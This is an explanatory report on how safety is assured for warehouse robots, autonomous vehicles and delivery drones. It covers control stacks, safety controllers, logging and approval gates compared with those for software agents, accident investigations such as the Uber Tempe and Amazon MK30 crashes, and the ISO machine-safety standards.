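# Safety assurance for AI in warehouse robots, vehicles and drones, and how its logging and audit rules differ from those for software agents

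## What is embodied AI, and what does assuring its safety involve?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and autonomous drones are familiar examples. These machines have mass and speed, so a software error can injure someone. The firms that build and run them therefore have to give regulators, customers and bystanders good reason to believe that the danger is acceptably small. Engineers call this work safety assurance. It begins at the design stage and should continue for as long as the machine is in use.

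The term "embodied AI" is fairly new and loosely defined. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use "embodied AI" and "physical AI" interchangeably for AI that works through a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define it more narrowly, including learning through perception and action. They acknowledge that the label is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent work from older robotics. The wider definition is more useful for safety because a vehicle whose software stays fixed between updates can injure a pedestrian as badly as one that learns while operating.

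A software agent carries out a task by calling digital tools such as databases, files and web services. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a typical agent as a language model that plans the steps, together with instructions, a memory and a set of tools. The word "software" is needed because some definitions of an AI agent also include robots. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*, for example, covers systems that act in both physical and virtual environments. The two categories also overlap in practice, since IMDA lists controlling devices among the things an agent's tools can do.

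Suppose a warehouse has to move a pallet from aisle 4 to the loading dock and update the stock system with its new location. A robot locates the pallet, lifts it, drives thirty metres past people and racking, and sets it down. A software agent reads the order, looks up the pallet's record and overwrites the location.

If a software agent writes the wrong location, a clerk can usually restore the old value, though the error may have spread by then. IMDA gives the example of a wrong inventory figure from one agent that leads others to order too much or too little stock. Some digital actions can't be undone, and IMDA includes permanent deletions, sent messages and payments among them. Still, a software agent can normally pause between two steps without making anything worse. A loaded robot keeps rolling for a while after the command to stop, and if it crushes someone's foot, the injury can't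 be reversed by restoring a backup.

### From sensor to motor

Roboticists call the chain of hardware and software between sensing and movement the control stack. In the pallet robot, it starts with sensors (cameras, laser scanners and wheel counters) that produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these measurements into objects and positions, for example by identifying a cluster of laser points as a rack or a person. A planning layer then picks a route and computes a trajectory, which is a path with speeds attached. Motion control compares that trajectory with the robot's measured movement many times a second and issues corrections. The actuators (motors, brakes and the lift) turn the corrections into force.

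These layers run at different speeds, and *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) explains why. The bottom layer has to correct disturbances as they happen, so it only has time for simple calculations. The planning layer looks further ahead and needs more computing, so it runs less often. The decision-making layer above it is the slowest and sets the mission, such as which places to visit. Trajectories travel down the stack, and the error between planned and actual motion travels back up.

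The table shows cycles per second for three example systems, with the length of one cycle in brackets. The rates for a typical four-rotor drone come from Gammelli and colleagues. *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives the rates for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. *Real-time motion planning and decision-making for a group of differential drive robots* (2022) gives the rates for a group of wheeled robots under one central computer.

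| Layer | Four-rotor drone | Four-legged robot | Wheeled robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | up to 1,000 (1 ms) | – | – |
| Perception | 30 for detecting objects (33 ms); 2 for the 3D map (500 ms) | 20 (50 ms) | 60, for position and speed (17 ms) |
| Planning | 10 (100 ms) | 100 (10 ms) | 1 (1,000 ms) |
| Motion control | 200 (5 ms) | 400 (2.5 ms) | 60 (17 ms) |

The planning figures differ by a factor of a hundred, mostly because "planning" means different things. ANYmal's planner computes the motion of every joint, while the wheeled robots' planner works out trajectories and decisions for the whole group. There is often another loop below motion control. On the wheeled robots, a small processor on each machine keeps the wheels at the commanded speed. All of these are research or textbook systems, so the figures for a commercial product may differ. Slow updates can leave a robot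 with outdated information about its surroundings. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres between updates of its 3D map, and has to rely on the faster object detector in the meantime.

Developers most often use learned components for perception. These components get their behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. Some newer designs merge several layers into a single trained model, which makes the boundaries in the table harder to find.

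Industrial robots that share a floor with people usually have a separate safety controller. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) places it between motion planning and the actuators. It is often a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer used to run factory machinery, with one or more certified laser scanners attached. The scanners monitor a zone around the robot. If anything enters the zone, the controller intervenes, and it can override any motion command from the layers above.

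The size of the zone depends on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second and two metres to stop from 2, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage. Automated guided vehicles, which follow set routes, rely on braking when an obstacle enters the zone. Autonomous mobile robots, which choose their own paths, try to plan routes that keep the zone clear, and the safety controller acts if something enters it anyway.

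This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to prove the perception software correct. The scanner only has to detect that something is there, without telling a person from a box. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies the same idea to an inspection robot. It leaves the ordinary navigation software unchanged and adds a separate, verified function that stops the robot when it comes close to an obstacle. This function is a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks a complex controller and can override it. A runtime monitor covers only the dangers it was programmed to detect. For example, a rule about obstacles does not prevent a badly stacked load from sliding off when the robot brakes.

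### Three ways for a robot to hurt someone

Safety engineers use some everyday words narrowly. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or surroundings. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a robot and pallet that together weigh a tonne and move at walking pace. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. IMDA similarly defines risk for software agents as a function of likelihood and impact. Safety measures can reduce risk without removing the hazard. For example, a barrier between workers and robots makes a collision less likely, and a lower speed limit makes it both less likely and less severe.

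Suppose the pallet robot runs into a worker. One possible cause is a fault such as a worn brake, a loose cable or a crashed program. Dealing with such faults is called functional safety, and engineers have done it for decades with backup components, self-tests and designs that stop the machine when something fails.

An accident can also happen when every part works. For example, a person detector trained on pictures of people standing up may miss a worker kneeling behind a half-wrapped pallet. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, calls a design's inability to handle such a situation functional insufficiency, and warns that methods built around faults may miss it. Exponent treats AI-specific risks, such as biased data and variable model behaviour, separately, but most of them look like the same problem, because the model behaves as its training shaped it to in circumstances that the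 training did not cover.

A robot can also become unsafe because someone interfered with it. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), a joint study by a standards body and a government agency, warns that a cyberattack or corrupted data can directly change how a machine moves, and recommends that engineers treat safety and security together. A separate safety controller may not prevent this. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstration in which the safety controller of an industrial transport robot was itself open to tampering, a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots that take their plans from language models also inherit those models' weakness to malicious instructions.

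It helps to distinguish these causes because ruling out one does little to rule out the others. Even very reliable brakes would not have protected the kneeling worker. After a fault, the records may show a dead sensor or a missing signal. After an insufficiency, they may show that every component was working, so an investigator has to determine how the software classified the worker. After an attack, the records are less trustworthy because the attacker may have altered them.

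### What the maker has to show

No test programme covers every situation, so makers limit their safety claims to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. In Exponent's example, a maker validates a mobile robot for a mapped warehouse aisle, with the expected lighting, floor, traffic and distance from workers. That validation does not extend to loading docks or construction sites, where obstacles behave less predictably. Our pallet robot, whose job ends at the loading dock, would need either more evidence or a handover point at the end of the aisle. Exponent also calls for a way to detect when the robot has left its domain, and a planned response.

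The response usually aims at a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk. For the pallet robot, that could mean standing still with the brakes on and the load lowered. Engineers call the manoeuvre that leads there the fallback. It needs thought because switching off the motors can be very dangerous, as it would be for a drone in mid-air.

Many makers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pallet robot, the top claim might be that it will not seriously injure anyone in the mapped aisles of one particular warehouse. The supporting claims might be that the scanner detects a leg at the edge of its zone, that the robot stops within that zone when fully loaded and at top speed, and that the site layout keeps it out of areas that nobody has tested. Each claim needs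 its own evidence, such as a certificate, a set of measured stops or a site inspection. Writing out the argument makes its gaps easier to see. If the engineers measured every stop on a dry floor, they have no evidence for the stopping claim on a wet one, and must either exclude wet floors from the stated use or test on them.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the machine, because warehouse robots, road vehicles and drones each have their own standards. A safety case can also become outdated. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore object that assurance typically ends at deployment, leaving the behaviour of updated systems ungoverned. This is a reasonable concern, because a retrained person detector is in effect a new part, and tests on the old one may no longer apply.

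### Logging, gating and auditing

Firms that deploy software agents face a similar question of trust, and much of the advice to them is to keep detailed logs and require approval before important actions. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) collects these practices and matches each to the problem it addresses, though it describes its findings as exploratory.

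A log is a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, decided or did. Without one, nobody can investigate an agent's actions or hold anyone to account. Singapore AISI wants developers to record the inputs, every tool call with its parameters and result, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also wants them to make any later tampering with the log detectable. For the change to the stock record, this comes to a few lines giving the order, the old and new locations, the time, and the agent's reason for the change. A log explains an action afterwards and can't prevent one on its own, but a monitoring program that reads it live can raise an alarm before the next step.

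A gate is a check, by a person or a program, that an action must pass before it happens, so it can prevent a mistake. IMDA suggests human approval only at significant steps, such as before an agent writes to a database or makes a payment, and acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. The pallet robot's safety controller is already a kind of automatic gate, because it can block any motion command. But it tests only whether the space around the robot is clear, while a human approver could judge whether the robot should be moving that pallet at all.

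An audit examines a system, its records or its maker's processes against stated criteria, including whether logs and human approvals are reliable. A log may omit an important event, and a supervisor who has approved four hundred requests in a shift may have stopped reading them. IMDA identifies alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a previously reliable system, and advises organisations to audit the human approvals as well as the agents. Robots are harder to audit. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore find that embodied systems act in real time with little oversight and that audits of how they handle private data give weak assurance. The two organisations propose standard fields for the logs.

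Speed makes these practices hard to use on a machine that moves. At 200 cycles a second, a drone's flight controller issues 720,000 commands an hour. A recorder can store them all, but no person will read each one. If every command had to wait five seconds for human approval, the first wait would delay the next thousand commands, and the drone would crash before the first approval arrived. A person can still approve the flight before take-off, or a change of destination on the way, because decisions at the top of the stack come slowly enough for human review.

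## What happens when a physical system fails, and what have its records shown?

The harm a moving machine can do to a person depends largely on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A falling machine gains energy in proportion to its mass and the height of the fall. The table uses round figures for three machines.

| Machine | Mass | Motion | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
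| Loaded warehouse robot | 600 kg | 2 m/s | 1.2 kJ |
| Car | 2,000 kg | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | about 180 kJ |
| Delivery drone | 35 kg | 60 m fall | up to 21 kJ |

A car at an ordinary town speed carries 150 times the energy of the robot. The drone is far lighter than either, but after a 60-metre fall it could hit the ground at 34 metres a second (about 120 km/h). Air resistance would slow it somewhat, so 21 kJ is an upper limit on its impact energy. The example is realistic for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which weighs more than 80 pounds (36 kg) according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. Two MK30s fell from about that height in 2024.

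The robot's 1.2 kJ of kinetic energy is about what a 60 kg person gains in a two-metre fall. Kinetic energy is a poor guide to the danger of crushing, though, because a robot that pins someone against a rack can keep pushing after it has lost its speed. MHL News' *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) describes a death in which an automated guided vehicle trapped a worker against racking. A spokesman for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told the magazine that the agency had not had this type of event before.

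Injuries like these happen in a second or less and often can't be reversed. They also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as those who share the road with a driverless car. By contrast, a company that gives a software agent access to its own stock system mainly puts its own stock at risk.

A software fault rarely affects only one vehicle, because all the vehicles in a fleet usually run the same program. Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles* reports that Zoox recalled 258 robotaxis after some braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions. A repair can spread just as widely. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its inquiry after a single software update had reached every affected car.

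One update may not be enough, though. In December 2025 Waymo, another robotaxi company, notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation into incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, a month after the recall notice.

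### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Uber gave investigators comprehensive data from the trip, which they used to work out how the software had interpreted the pedestrian from moment to moment. They published the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

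| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (km/h) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Staying still |
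| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision. At its recorded speed, it needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set.

Uber's car drove on because its software never detected that the pedestrian was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software also predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each time the classification switched between "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle", the software therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

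The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take control. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, and nothing alerted the operator that it had begun.

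When it ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the car to sound a warning and slow down gradually in that situation, and had ruled out braking hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Another camera, pointed at the operator, recorded her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds to about one second before the impact. She had looked there for 34 percent of the driving time on public roads. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

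The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, which in the NTSB's view removed a layer of protection.

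The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem was a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts worked but the design could not handle the situation. It happened even though Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Even such full data left some gaps. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators couldn't tell whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel. The video didn't reliably show what she could have seen, because it made the road look darker than investigators found it when they visited at the same time of night. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber gave the NTSB its own estimate that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

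### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In Tempe, investigators had the data and interpreted it themselves. After a robotaxi accident in San Francisco five years later, regulators relied on the operator, Cruise, to tell them what its recordings showed.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also struck her. The software misclassified this second impact as a side-on collision, according to CarExpert, and the car used its fallback of pulling over when it should have made an emergency stop. It dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), but she survived.

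Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had handled the aftermath. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents, according to Cruise. It found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging.

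Playing the video did not reliably inform officials that a Cruise driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. Connection problems probably kept them from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. Cruise preferred to let the "video speak for itself", and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it, as The Verge Today's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report* recounts.

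Quinn Emanuel said that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in those briefings, but it concluded that Cruise's passive approach reflected a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know, and when (as quoted in Fortune, 2024). The firm also found that Cruise had shown the media an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver.

After the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, according to Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations, which Smart Cities Dive reported were in addition to inquiries by NHTSA and California's utilities commission.

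The law firm's account calls for caution because, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out, the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report details what Cruise's staff said to each other and to officials, but includes almost nothing about what Cruise told GM, its owner.

### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

The NTSB investigates accidents without assigning blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Courts hearing those suits do assign blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how to divide responsibility for a death between the driver and Tesla.

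On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and collision warnings but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. A two-tonne car at that speed has about 770 kJ of kinetic energy, more than four times the figure for the car in the table above.

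A Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, rejecting its argument that the driver was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages as $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence more than supported it.

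Tesla appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, objecting that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the punitive damages, arguing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the entire judgment. If the court won't do that, the three states want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

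The objection to the punitive damages doesn't dispute the finding that Tesla shared responsibility, but the Chamber's objection does, because it challenges what a carmaker owes the public. Even if the verdict survives, it will provide little information about how the system behaved in the seconds before the crash. The percentage of fault a jury assigns also reflects matters that no sensor records. For example, the victims' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

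As in the Tempe crash, the person who was supposed to supervise the machine was looking away because of a phone.

### Amazon's delivery drones

The MK30 has six propellers and flies at about 67 mph (108 km/h) without a pilot steering it. It descends over a customer's garden, drops a package of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet, and returns to its base.

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone was about to land at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, after a practice delivery when it cut power to all its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, attributes both shutdowns to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The readings led the software to treat the drones as already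 on the ground, where it would have been right to shut down the motors.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Two press accounts also blame the update but differ on what triggered the fault. Bloomberg, which had seen NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

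There is also a dispute over whether older hardware would have prevented the crashes. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a wrong lidar reading could not have stopped the motors on its own. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replace the prongs' function. The NTSB's one-sentence statement of the cause does not mention the prongs. Amazon later changed the system to combine several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, which suggests the MK30 had relied too heavily on lidar.

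Two other accidents at Pendleton are less alarming. In September 2024, two drones collided during tests of how they fly with a failed engine. In February 2025, Amazon tested how the MK30 reacts to obstacles by leaving a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone overhead. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Amazon says that trials at the closed site are meant to push the drones to their limits and that it expects some losses there.

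The next accident happened during ordinary deliveries. On 1 October 2025 two MK30s flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's account of the first collision appears on an independent website, as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). It includes a precise timeline:

- At 05:30 the crane arrived at the building site.
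- At about 06:58 Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles and found none. Their next scan was due around midday.
- Between 07:30 and 08:00 the crane's crew raised it. The operator later estimated its height at about 197 feet (60 metres).
- At 09:49 the first drone hit the boom. It had been flying at its planned height of about 200 feet.

The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56, seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped, and headed for the same crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) doesn't explain why the second drone still took off after the first was lost. Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB lists no injuries, although Gizmodo mentions that someone needed to be checked for smoke inhalation.

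The flight data give each drone's position and height to the second. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 feet within four seconds, but the track alone can't show whether it began to descend before or after it hit the crane. Neither account covers what the drones' cameras and obstacle sensors detected, and neither gives a probable cause.

Amazon said within a day that its own review had found no problem with the drones or their technology. But it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. More frequent inspections would help, since the morning scan had missed the crane by about half an hour. However, the drones were flying in daylight with ten miles of visibility, and Amazon says the MK30 can detect obstacles on its own. Outsiders cannot check Amazon's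 conclusion without the sensor data. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed with it, saying that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

More MK30 crashes have followed. In November 2025, a drone clipped an internet cable while taking off from a garden in Waco, Texas, then made a controlled emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, looked into it, but the NTSB considered it too minor to investigate. FLYING reports that another drone crashed into an apartment building near Dallas a few months later.

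On 20 November 2026 an MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable as it took off in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller, hit a neighbour's garage and got caught in power lines, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). The customer, who was watching, told a local television station that he realised the drone was under a wire and would rise into it. The FAA is investigating.

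The two cable strikes, a year apart, suggest that thin overhead wires are still a problem for the MK30. They don't show how often it crashes. Amazon reports nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, but calculating a crash rate would also require a complete count of accidents.

### Warehouses

There is much less public information about warehouse accidents. One of the better accounts is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), by the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work. It concerns a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant who died in December 2015.

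The plant used driverless forklifts to move pallets. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the object. Strips of torn plastic wrapping often stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. On the day of the accident, an alarm sounded, and a colleague then found the coordinator slumped over one of the forklifts. It began to move again before the colleague could reach it and press the emergency stop.

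Investigators believe the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a piece of plastic. The sensors did not cover that space. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle's wheel cover. In its manual, the manufacturer told workers to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, which would have prevented the machine from restarting on its own. The vehicle also carried warnings to keep out from under the forks.

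The sensors detected the plastic and the forklift stopped. The danger came from the restart, because removing the obstacle allowed the forklift to move again whether or not the worker intended it. The investigators recommended better written procedures, training and spot checks. Those measures depend on workers following the rule at every alarm, in a plant where alarms were frequent. A forklift that always waited for a manual restart would not have depended on workers remembering the rule.

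The investigators called their account preliminary, and it does not refer to any data from the forklift. They inferred the sequence of events from the scene and from what other employees told them. A log of when the sensor cleared and when the forks moved could have confirmed or disproved that sequence.

The same programme has examined a second new type of robot after incidents that severely injured two workers, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. Such investigations can explain how an individual was hurt. To find out whether warehouses with robots are more dangerous than those without, researchers need injury rates, which are the number of injuries for a given number of hours worked.

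OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" lists individual accidents up to February 2024. Many of the entries have little to do with warehouses. Of the four most recent, three come from factories, and one of those three concerns an employee who died of natural causes. The list shows that robots have killed people at work, but nobody can calculate a rate from it because it doesn't include hours worked or the number of robots in use.

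It is even less useful for separating the effect of robots from the effect of work pace. Suppose a warehouse introduces robots that bring shelves to its workers. The workers no longer walk between aisles, so managers may expect each of them to handle more items an hour. If someone then injures a shoulder through constant reaching, a search for robot accidents will probably miss the case because no robot touched them, even though the robots made the faster pace possible.

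Injury rates alone wouldn't show whether robots make a warehouse more dangerous. A robotic warehouse with a high rate might also have stricter quotas, heavier goods or less experienced staff than the one it is compared with. A convincing study would follow the same sites before and after they installed robots, record how many items each worker handled per hour, and include some sites that raised their quotas without installing robots. Otherwise, a rise in strains and sprains could come from the robots, the quotas or both.

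## How is a warehouse robot shown to be safe?

Injury statistics can't yet show how dangerous warehouse robots are, so a manufacturer has to base its argument for safety mostly on the robot's design. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, reduce each risk in a fixed order, and test whether the protection works. International standards specify the order, many of the tests, and how reliable the protection has to be.

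### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

ISO 12100, a general machine safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first try to remove or reduce a hazard by changing the machine itself. They then guard against the remaining risk with technical measures, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine. Warnings, instructions and training come last because they only work when people notice and follow them.

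Suppose our pallet robot shares an aisle with workers. The best solution is to give it its own aisle. If the building is too small for that, the maker can lower the top speed from 2 metres per second to 1, which cuts the kinetic energy of a 600 kg robot from 1.2 kJ to 0.3 kJ. The site can also leave enough room beside the route that the robot can't pin anyone against a rack. The laser scanner and pressure-sensitive bumper come next, and stop the robot when someone is in the way. Floor markings, a flashing light and staff training reduce the remaining risk.

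The driverless forklift that killed a dock coordinator in 2015 relied on this last step, instructions and warnings, to protect anyone under its forks from an automatic restart. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), the standard for driverless trucks, now has a clause on avoiding automatic restart. Judging by the previous edition, the clause still allows some automatic restarts. According to *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, a truck may restart by itself without detecting people in places where there is more than half a metre of clearance and a risk assessment finds the restart acceptable.

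### Which standard covers which machine

| Standard | Current edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023 | Driverless trucks and the areas they run in |
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their installation |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | 2025 | The US version of ISO 10218, with an added part for users |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Part 1: 2020, reaffirmed 2026; Part 2: 2023; Part 3: 2026 | Industrial mobile robots, from manufacture to daily use |
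| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | The reliability of safety functions in machine controls |

ISO 3691-4 is the closest standard for the pallet robot, since it covers both automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It excludes public roads and trucks meant for areas open to the public. The standard may soon change, because ISO (2026) has issued a draft revision, which was open for public enquiry until 9 September.

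It also sets requirements for the building. According to the extract of the 2020 edition that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, a truck may travel at its full rated speed if it has more than half a metre of clearance ahead and on both sides and its person detection is active. If the detection is muted, the limit drops to 0.3 metres per second and the floor needs markings or extra warnings. At that speed our loaded robot has only 27 joules of kinetic energy, but it could still crush a foot.

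ISO 10218 is relevant if the robot carries an arm. In Part 1, ISO (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because much of the danger depends on the tool it holds and where it works. Part 2 covers the finished installation. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" for the same reason. An arm that can safely move foam blocks beside a worker may be dangerous when it moves knives.

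R15.08 divides the work between three parties. According to ANSI, Part 1 is for the manufacturer, Part 2 covers adapting robots and fleets to a particular site, and Part 3 describes the duties of the company that uses them. Part 1 is mainly for workplaces where the people around the robots are trained. A visiting lorry driver crossing the loading dock may not be, so the site has to keep such people away from the robots or protect them in some other way.

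### How often the protection may fail

A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The pallet robot's most important one runs from the scanner through the safety controller to the brakes. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. The last column converts these ranges into the average time between dangerous failures for one machine that runs continuously.

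| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 listed 27 safety functions with minimum levels. TÜV Rheinland reports that detecting people and controlling the brakes both had to reach level d, while the parking brake needed only level b. The edition set no level for steering, which TÜV Rheinland counts as a limitation.

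A dangerous failure is rare in any one robot at level d, but large companies run many robots. Two hundred robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, accumulate a million hours a year. Across that fleet, person detection would have about one dangerous failure a year at the weak end of level d, and about one in ten years at the strong end. A dangerous failure means the robot would not stop if someone were in the way. Whether anyone is hurt depends on how soon the robot detects the fault and whether someone walks in front of it first.

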